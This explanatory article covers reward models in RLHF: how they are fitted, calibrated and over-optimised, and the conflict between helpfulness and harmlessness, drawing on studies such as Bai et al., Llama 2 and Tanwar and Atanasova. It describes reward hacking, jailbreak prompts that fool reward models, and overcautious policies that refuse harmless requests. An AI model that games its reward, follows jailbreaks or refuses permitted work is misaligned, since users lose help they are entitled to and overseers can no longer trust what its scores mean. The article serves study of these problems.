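# Can a learned reward model stand in for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and how do policies exploit its errors?

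## What is a reward model, and what would make one reliable?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models to train language models for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a formula. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether advice about a quarrel with a landlord is useful, tactful and safe. People can compare two pieces of advice and pick the better one, so a reward model learns from a limited number of these choices and predicts preferences for responses that no one has compared.

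The training method built on this idea is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers often want the one number to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which sometimes conflict. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write that automatic checkers complement RLHF but don't replace it, because a checker can confirm that an answer is correct but cannot measure helpfulness, safety or tone.

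### What raters choose between

The pipeline usually starts with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. This model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Choosing between two responses takes much less work than writing an ideal answer, so comparisons are easier to collect than example answers.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic documented an early version in unusual detail in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model that gave two candidate replies at every turn. They chose one, and the conversation continued from it. They also marked how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted the others equally. Their first batch held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and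 42,000 for harmlessness.

In general terms, helpfulness is how well a response serves the user's legitimate request, and harmlessness is how well it avoids assisting or causing harm. Bai and colleagues deliberately left the definitions open, so in the data both words mean what the crowdworkers took them to mean. To produce the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. The researchers told them in the instructions that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links.

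To collect harmlessness data, crowdworkers red-teamed the model. They tried to provoke it into using toxic language or aiding a harmful goal, such as planning a bank robbery, and then chose the *more harmful* of two replies. The reward model learned to score the other reply higher. A harmlessness label therefore records only that one reply was less harmful than the other, so the preferred reply may still be harmful. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

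### Turning choices into a score

To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer with one output. Call that output $r(x, y)$, the score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Something has to connect scores to choices, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores, written here as $\Delta$:

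$$P(\text{rater prefers } y_w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

A score gap of 0 between two responses predicts an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring response, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Bai and colleagues equate one point of score with about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the response the rater chose and $y_l$ for the one the rater passed over, it minimises the average of this loss over all labelled pairs:

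$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}\right]$$

If the network scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the pair contributes a loss of 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the rejected response is 2 points ahead. Training therefore adjusts the network mostly in response to pairs that it ranks wrongly or cannot separate.

The loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt, and this has an odd consequence. Add any constant $c(x)$ to every score for one prompt, and it cancels:

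$$\big[r(x, y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x, y_l) + c(x)\big] = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a tax question at 3 and 1, and two answers to a cooking question at 0 and −1. Adding 10 to both cooking scores leaves the loss unchanged but makes both cooking answers outscore both tax answers. The data can't show which set of scores is right, because no rater compared a tax answer with a cooking answer.

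Developers choose where to set zero on a reward model's scale. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) shifted scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) shifted them so that the untrained policy's responses averaged 0. But shifting every score by the same amount cannot make scores comparable across prompts, so a safety filter that blocks every response below a fixed threshold is poorly justified. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an additional calibration step for such uses, because a single score can't be interpreted as a probability.

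### Putting the score to work

After fitting the reward model, developers freeze its weights and use its scores to train a second network, the policy. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. A reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization, samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and raises the probability of those that scored well.

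A policy free to move anywhere could end up producing strange text that happens to score highly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the policy's own starting point. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

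where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and it is 0 when the two distributions are identical. A policy that always gave the same response, which the reference model would give one time in a thousand, would have a divergence of 6.9 nats.

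The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. If one response scores 2 points above another, its odds relative to the other increase by a factor of about 7 when $\beta$ is 1, and about 485 million when $\beta$ is 0.1. Training runs may not get close to that optimum. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary. The divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward.

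The arbitrary constants for each prompt do not matter here. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy under this objective.

Best-of-*n* sampling uses the score without further training. The policy writes *n* responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This also moves the distribution of final responses away from the starting point, by an amount that Gao and colleagues compute as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is 1.8 nats for the best of 16, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

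The reward model is frozen only within a single round of training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) points out that production pipelines rarely stop after one round. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models roughly every week for part of their project, though the policy still trained against a fixed one within each round.

### Three senses of "reliable"

The most common test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the response the rater chose, measured on comparisons held out of training. Random guessing gets 50%. Accuracy depends on the test set as well as the model. One of Bai and colleagues' reward models scored 74% on pairs from their earliest chat model and 67% on pairs from their later, better ones, where the two replies were harder to tell apart.

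Calibration, a different property, means that the probabilities implied by the score gaps match the rates at which people choose. When a calibrated model scores one response one point higher than another, raters should prefer that response about 73% of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measure miscalibration in *Calibrated Preference Learning* by sorting predictions into bins by predicted probability, taking the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averaging those differences, weighted by bin size.

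A reward model's accuracy does not guarantee its calibration, or vice versa. Multiplying every score by 10 preserves the ranking of every pair, but it turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 10 and a 73% prediction into near-certainty. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated if the pairs come in random order, but useless for telling better responses from worse ones. Real reward models are less extreme. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the reward model must pick the best of four responses, Thies and colleagues found that calibration and accuracy correlated strongly but imperfectly, with the weakest correlation in mathematics and in following precise instructions.

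Calibration matters for training because reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward model's scores as well as how they rank responses. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, while those trained on both goals were slightly under-confident: raters agreed with them somewhat more often than the gaps between scores implied. Bai and colleagues treated good calibration as a reason to trust that a given reward would correspond to a predictable rate of human preference, within the range of scores they had checked.

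Neither property guarantees that a reward model will stay correct on the responses a policy finds by optimising for high scores. Suppose a model scores every response correctly except one in a thousand, which it scores far too high. These errors barely lower its accuracy on ordinary pairs, but best-of-1,000 sampling will draw at least one such response about 63% of the time, and will return one whenever it does. *EvoRS (2026)*, a paper on reward systems for open-ended tasks, concludes that researchers must test reliability on responses generated during optimisation, and that a useful reward must also distinguish among several responses to the same prompt.

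This third property is the hardest to measure because it requires both the true reward, the quality that developers actually want, and the proxy reward, the score from the learned model. The most direct method is to save copies of the policy during training and have people compare their responses, which is slow and expensive. Bai and colleagues also tried a cheaper method. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, then trained the policy against one model and tracked its score on the other. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model, which labelled the data for smaller proxy models and let the researchers compute the true reward at every step.

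### Over-optimisation and overfitting

Over-optimisation happens when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, typically after both have improved for a while. The gap comes from reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high score without the quality the score was supposed to measure.

Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes the two by what the researcher measures. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, so one metric gives different results on two sets of data. An over-optimised policy gets higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but a higher score no longer means a response closer to what users want.

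A reward model trained on the choices of raters who tend to favour longer answers may predict their choices on held-out pairs very well, without overfitting, yet a policy can still raise its score by padding its answers. Overfitting can also add accidental errors for the policy to exploit. Bai and colleagues' split-half test can detect these accidental errors because the two models, each trained on half the data, will have different ones. The test may miss a length bias that both halves share, and Bai and colleagues warned that their two models might fail in correlated ways.

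### Four premises

The claim that a frozen reward model can score any response reliably, for helpfulness and harmlessness together, depends on four separate premises.

1. *The labels express what is wanted.* Lambert calls preference data a proxy signal, something developers use because they cannot write the real target as a loss function. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course lists ways in which the proxy might slip: preferences drift, depend on framing, sometimes run in circles, and have many dimensions that a reward model squeezes into one number.

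2. *The model fits the labels.* This takes enough data, and it also takes raters who behave roughly as Bradley–Terry assumes. If they prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula requires them to prefer A to C 88% of the time. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, ask why a model first developed for matching players in games should suit language at all, when raters compare each response with so few others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local approximation that makes no claim about human values being literally scalar.

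3. *The fit holds for the responses a changed policy writes.* Raters judged responses from earlier models. As training proceeds, Liu and colleagues note, the policy may come to favour responses that were rare in the labelled data or missing from it altogether. Researchers call such responses out of distribution.

4. *Optimisation does not seek out the errors that remain.* This is a stronger condition than good average accuracy on new responses. A reward model could be just as accurate on the new policy's responses as on the old ones and still fail here, if the responses with the very highest scores are the ones it overrates.

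## Can one score stand for both helpfulness and harmlessness?

A reward model scores a response together with its prompt, so it can favour answering one request and refusing another. For a question about a bank's opening hours, it might score an answer 3 and a refusal −2. For a request to help rob the bank, it might score a plan −4 and a refusal 2. If raters can rank the responses to each prompt consistently, some single score reproduces all of those rankings. A single score is therefore possible despite the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but the conflict limits what developers can do with the score and makes it harder to learn from the data they usually collect.

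### What one number leaves out

Reinforcement learning needs more than a ranking, because it raises the policy's *average* score over many possible responses. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which averages of a single number can represent someone's preferences between gambles. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates these conditions as four axioms, two of which are problematic when the score has to cover harm. Independence requires that if policy A is better than policy B, A stays better than B when each is mixed in equal parts with the same third policy. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

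A limit on the rate of harm can violate independence, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out for decision problems with constraints. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy that gives harmful responses at most 1% of the time. Policy A scores 5 for helpfulness and never does harm. Policy B scores 8 but does harm 2% of the time, so the developer prefers A. Now suppose A handles half of all conversations and the developer chooses between A and B for the other half. Using B there gives an average helpfulness of 6.5 and a harm rate of 1%, which meets the limit, so the developer now prefers B.

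No fixed penalty for harm produces this pattern. If the score subtracts more than 1.5 points of helpfulness for each percentage point of harm, A beats both B and the half-and-half mixture. If it subtracts less, both beat A, even though B breaks the limit. A developer can still search for a penalty that happens to keep one policy within the limit on one set of prompts, but a frozen reward model applies the same penalty when the prompts or the policy change.

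An absolute ban violates continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues write it as an axiom called Safety First: for an unsafe outcome $o^\dagger$, any safe gambles $p$ and $q$, and any probability $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q$$

If safety has absolute priority, any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one. A finite penalty cannot represent this preference. If a catastrophe scores −1,000, a policy that otherwise scores 3 has a higher expected score than a safe policy that scores 1 whenever the risk is below about 0.2%. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that such preferences need a reward with two components, where safety is compared first and the ordinary reward only breaks ties.

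Few developers would want that rule for every kind of harm. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so two policies would rarely tie on safety, and helpfulness would hardly ever count. For rudeness or mildly bad advice, a penalty that enough helpfulness can outweigh is more sensible. The argument applies to the few harms that a developer would not accept for any amount of convenience.

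A score fitted to comparisons also doesn't measure how much is at stake. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two replies' scores reflects how consistently raters choose one over the other. The gap is 4.6 points whether 99% of raters choose a polite reply over an insulting one or 99% choose a refusal over instructions for a poison. Bai and colleagues saw "no good reason" to use the preference score directly as the reward, and expected that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve a model's worst responses, but they kept the plain score for simplicity.

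Adding the goals together also discards information. A total of 1 could mean 4 points of help minus 3 of harm, or 1 point of help and no harm. A developer who sees only the total cannot tell a dangerous answer from a weak one, and cannot later make the same reward model stricter for a children's tutor and more permissive for a toxicology laboratory. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) makes flexibility a main argument for rewards with several components, because an agent can follow one trade-off while learning about others it may need later. Training separate reward and cost models is one way to keep the components apart.

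*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a single reward cannot encode goals that involve incomparability, where two options are neither better or worse than each other nor equally good, or incommensurability, where two values share no common measure. Someone might find it impossible to rank a frank answer about suicide methods against a gentle refusal. A rating interface that requires a choice records that hesitation as a preference, or the hesitation is lost if the developers discard weak preferences, as Anthropic's researchers did.

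### Mixing the two kinds of data

Even if a suitable score exists, a network still has to learn it. Bai and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training reward models on blends of their helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. They kept every blend at 42,000 comparisons so that differences in accuracy would come from the proportions, not the amount of data. They repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

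Models trained on only one goal scored far below 50% on the other. They would have scored about 50% if the goals were unrelated, so the features one set of raters rewarded, such as a full and direct answer, were often the ones the other set penalised.

The blends did much better. Reward models trained on both kinds of data learned to favour help in ordinary conversations and refusals in harmful ones, and the larger models were less sensitive to the exact proportions. Bai and colleagues then kept the data fixed and multiplied the harmlessness part of the loss by a weight, $\lambda$:

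$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 cost the 13-million-parameter model 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, but the 52-billion-parameter model only 1.5%.

They explain this by suggesting that a reward model trained on both goals may first classify the conversation and then apply the matching standard. Larger models would do better because they are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. Another of their experiments makes this plausible. They built a detector that used the 52B model's internal activations to measure how far a prompt lay from the helpfulness data. Without any harmful examples to learn from, it ranked a random red-teaming prompt as farther from that data than a random ordinary prompt about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, a similar detector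 ranked the pair correctly 94% of the time.

The conflict also seems specific to helpfulness and harmlessness, since having several tasks to learn was not enough to cause a loss. When Bai and colleagues added comparisons of article summaries to the mixture, large reward models did as well on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness as models trained on each kind of data alone.

### No example of a good reply

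A reward model can sort prompts correctly without learning which response to a harmful prompt is best. Conversations in Anthropic's helpfulness data tended to improve as they went on, but those in the harmlessness data got worse because red-teamers picked the *more harmful* reply at every turn. After the first turn, the harmlessness data contained almost no examples of an assistant handling a dangerous conversation well.

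A policy can reach a high harmlessness score more easily than a high helpfulness score. Once it can recognise red-teaming prompts, it can learn to reply "I can't answer that", which scores well on nearly any of them. Being helpful takes knowledge and skill, and there is usually room to improve. When Bai and colleagues tracked an early policy during training, its harmlessness scores rose to the upper edge of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed within the normal range. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, and linked this to policies that gave exaggeratedly cautious replies to any remotely sensitive question.

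They had hoped for what they called "hostage negotiation", in which the assistant explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. The reward model had little basis for scoring such a reply above a flat refusal. Later data collection did not fill the gap. The next batch had 52,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 for harmlessness, and the last had 22,000 for helpfulness and none for harmlessness. The researchers partly fixed the imbalance by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They advised others to have raters choose the best reply, although in early trials crowdworkers had found it confusing to provoke harm while picking the least harmful response.

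These choices affect other research because Anthropic published the comparisons as a dataset, HH-RLHF, which many researchers now use to study the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, found quality problems and an unclear definition of "harmlessness", though its manual reading covered only a small subset. Still, some of the conflict that researchers measure with HH-RLHF probably comes from how Anthropic collected the data, and it might have been smaller if raters had rewarded good replies to harmful requests.

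### When raters apply different standards

Another problem with the combined data is that each label records which reply won but not whether the rater was judging help or harm. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call any unrecorded influence on a rater's choice *hidden context*. It could be the standard the rater applied, the rater's identity or the day of the week.

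"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that a Bradley–Terry fit combines preferences across hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that it beats the other available responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give every response its own score.

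How a single score ranks two responses can depend on which other responses raters saw. Suppose 60% of labels come from raters judging helpfulness and 40% from raters judging safety, and a risky request has three possible responses: a full answer, a careful partial answer and a refusal. The helpfulness raters rank them in that order. The safety raters put the partial answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last. The full answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The partial answer beats the full answer only 40% of the time but always beats the refusal, so it averages 70% and gets the highest score. If the data contained no refusals, the full answer would score highest.

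This calculation leaves out the severity of the harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues show the same problem with a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Showing it adds 1.2 units per user on average, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score responses that leave it out higher. They also prove that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone, however many it has. But when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, the learned order usually matches the order of average value.

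Their experiment on HH-RLHF shows what can happen when one dataset combines two standards. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness half, one on the harmlessness half and one on both. They then tested each model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. They gave the model a safe response and a harmful response to each prompt and counted how often it preferred the harmful one.

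| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but still scored the harmful response higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. The harmlessness-only model did no worse than guessing on helpfulness, whereas Bai and colleagues found accuracy far below chance. How strongly the two goals conflict seems to depend on the model and training set-up as well as the labels.

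The context is also only partly hidden, because the prompt usually shows which half of the data it came from. Bai and colleagues' idea of a model that first classifies the conversation relies on this. Jailbreaks attack the classification step. For example, one of the test prompts asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, which looks like an ordinary writing task. A reward model that applies the helpfulness standard to this prompt will prefer the article to a refusal.

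Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to predict a spread of scores for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and training minimises the following loss when raters prefer response $a$ to response $b$:

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A large $\sigma$ indicates that people judging by different standards would disagree about the response, and more data would not remove that disagreement. The method detected the mixture of standards without anyone labelling it: the text explained a 0.89 share of the variation in scores for a model trained on helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and only 0.53 for both together.

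A developer can then rank responses by a pessimistic estimate, such as the score a response has only a 1% chance of falling below. A harmful answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 gets about −2.7 on this measure, while a refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets about −0.2. A second version of the method spreads probability over a fixed set of scores. With that version, the pessimistic rule cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4%, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary combined model, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from the pessimism, since without it the same model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time.

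### Inside reward models trained on both goals

Four years after Bai and colleagues' mixing experiments, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked inside the networks for the cause of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, starting from six language models in the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families. They trained each one on helpfulness, harmlessness or both, with three random seeds per setting. They then tested the reward models on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from three public benchmarks.

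The contrast is clearest on XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution. A model should refuse some of its prompts and answer others that only sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the right kind of response higher.

| Training data | Should refuse | Should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
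| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The specialists hardly distinguished between the two kinds of prompt. One favoured refusing nearly everything and the other answering nearly everything, so each averaged just over 50% across the two columns. Only the mixed models had learned much about when to refuse. They averaged 75%, although a different specialist scored higher in each column.

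Tanwar and Atanasova summarise the losses with a measure they call behavioural retention. If $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ are the sets of test items that the helpfulness, harmlessness and mixed models get right, then

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

Retention is the fraction of items that at least one specialist got right that the mixed model also got right. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It was high for simple behaviour, at 0.96 on one set of ordinary instruction-following pairs and 0.87 on refusing offensive requests. It was only about 0.24 on pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which a polished response fails to follow the instruction. Even where the mixed models chose correctly, their scores were clustered closer to zero, as one would expect from conflicting labels.

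The averages probably overstate how much skill the mixed models lost. On the "neighbour" pairs in LLMBar, where the wrong response answers a similar but different question, the harmlessness specialists were right 74% of the time and the helpfulness specialists 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to deceive. But on easy instruction-following pairs the figures were 18% and 87%, almost the reverse. The harmlessness specialists may simply have tended to pick whatever the helpfulness specialists would reject, which works only when the more polished response is wrong. If so, retention counts those lucky successes as behaviour the mixed model failed to keep.

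Tanwar and Atanasova picked out the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on each specialist's own kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50% (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set), compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. The two goals therefore share more of the network than chance would predict, by about 20 percentage points.

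The researchers then switched off groups of neurons by setting their activations to zero. In the mixed models, removing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons found in only one of the sets lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, but its size alone would hardly explain such a big difference.

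Switching off the specialists' neurons gave a more ambiguous result. Harmlessness specialists lost about 12 points on harmlessness tasks and gained slightly on helpfulness tasks. Helpfulness specialists lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each set of neurons supports its own goal and suppresses the opposing one. However, any damage to a model tends to push its accuracy towards chance, which raises scores that started far below chance. The harmlessness specialists' accuracy on XSTest's "should respond" prompts rose from 6% to 33%, still below the 50% expected by chance.

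A patching test gives better evidence of conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model and checked whether the two patches moved its accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons, so the same neurons carried incompatible signals depending on which goal they had been trained for. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, and −0.04 is too close to zero to show much.

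### Whether larger models escape the conflict

Tanwar and Atanasova's largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of the size of Bai and colleagues' largest. Their results explain how small reward models struggle with two goals, but cannot be used to test the claim that larger models stop struggling. Within this range, the mixed model's shortfall against the specialists shrank with scale in one model family but not in the other. In the SmolLM2 family, its accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons was below the specialists' average by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. In the GPT-2 family, the shortfall was 5, 4 and 6 points from the smallest model to the largest.

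Even the 1.7-billion-parameter model had trouble with harmless prompts that sounded alarming, a weakness that its overall accuracy hides. It favoured answering on only 68% of these prompts in XSTest, up from 66% for the smallest SmolLM2 model. Extra size helped much more on the prompts that deserved refusal, where the share on which the model favoured refusing rose from 70% to 98%.

Comparisons between larger, finished systems also suggest a trade-off, though less firmly than they first appear to. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 19 reward models and general chatbots acting as judges on real user prompts, covering 37 helpfulness and 12 harmlessness scenarios. Among the top ten, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings had a correlation of −0.57. Starling-RM-34B, the best of the dedicated reward models on harmlessness, was middling on helpfulness, while Eurus-RM-7B showed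 the opposite pattern.

Part of that negative correlation comes from looking only at the top ten systems. A system that is mediocre on one goal can reach the top ten only by being strong on the other, so the goals will look opposed within that group even if they are not. Ranking all 19 systems by their average scores gives a correlation of about +0.7, because the weaker systems tended to be worse at both. Some chatbots also lost points on harmlessness because their safety rules stopped them from judging harmful text. General ability raises both scores, and the trade-off appears mainly among systems that are already good. All the leading systems still showed this trade-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was the best judge of helpfulness but picked the most harmless response from a list only 52% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o.

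## Does scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately solve the conflict?

If developers train one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety instead of mixing the data, raters know which standard to apply, and developers can change the trade-off without collecting new comparisons. But reinforcement learning still needs a single number to maximize, so developers have to choose a rule for combining the two scores, and that rule must still trade helpfulness against safety when they conflict.

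### What separate models gain

*Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models that Meta trained for its chat models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each outperformed the other on its own goal, though the margin on safety was small. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model matched raters' choices 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety comparisons, the safety model matched them 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

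The helpfulness model also trained on safety comparisons, and about 10% of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness, which made the safety model more accurate when both responses were safe. Mixing the data was probably a sensible precaution, since Tanwar and Atanasova's models trained only on harmlessness favoured refusing nearly everything that sounded alarming.

Separate labels also make the raters' task clearer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers mark each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then rank the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Even with separate labels, they still disagreed about a third of the time.

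### Three ways to combine two scores

Suppose one user asks how to pick a lock, and another asks how to pick a neighbour's lock to burgle her flat. The first request is borderline and the second is harmful. The policy could give full instructions, give a partial answer that explains how locks work and suggests a locksmith, or refuse. The table lists invented scores from 0 to 1 for each response's helpfulness ($h$) and safety ($s$).

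| Response | Harmful request: $h$ | Harmful request: $s$ | Borderline request: $h$ | Borderline request: $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Partial answer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The simplest rule is a weighted sum, $h + w s$, where the developer chooses the weight $w$. With a weight of 1, the partial answer scores highest for the harmful request (1.3, against 1.1 for refusing), and full instructions score highest for the borderline one. With a weight of 0.25, full instructions score highest for both. With a weight of 3, refusing scores highest for the harmful request, and the partial answer scores highest for the borderline one.

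Llama 2's developers used a switch instead. They tagged the prompts that might elicit unsafe responses, and for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ they used

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged, or } s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They then rescaled the result and subtracted a KL penalty. If both lock-picking prompts carry the tag, only the safety score counts, and refusal scores highest for both. If neither does, the harmful instructions still score 0.05 because they fall below the safety threshold, so the partial answer scores highest at 0.5, while the borderline request gets full instructions.

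The threshold is a weak backup for the tags. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored that low. If the prompt had no tag and the safety model had scored the burglar's instructions at 0.2, they would have received their full helpfulness score of 0.9 and won.

A third rule maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, such as requiring the policy's *average* safety to be at least 0.75. If the two requests are equally common, the best policy gives the burglar the partial answer and the curious user full instructions, which averages exactly 0.75. But if each request makes up 1% of the prompts and the rest are cooking questions with perfectly safe answers, the average is about 0.99 even when both users get full instructions. The constraint then has no effect, so the best policy gives the burglar full instructions.

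| Rule | Harmful request | Borderline request |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $w = 0.25$ | Full instructions | Full instructions |
| Weighted sum, $w = 1$ | Partial answer | Full instructions |
| Weighted sum, $w = 3$ | Refusal | Partial answer |
| Switch, both prompts tagged | Refusal | Refusal |
| Switch, neither prompt tagged | Partial answer | Full instructions |
| Average safety of at least 0.75, each request half of prompts | Partial answer | Full instructions |
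| Average safety of at least 0.75, each request 1% of prompts | Full instructions | Full instructions |

The scores are the same in every row. The outcome changes with a weight, a prompt label or the mix of prompts, none of which comes from the reward models.

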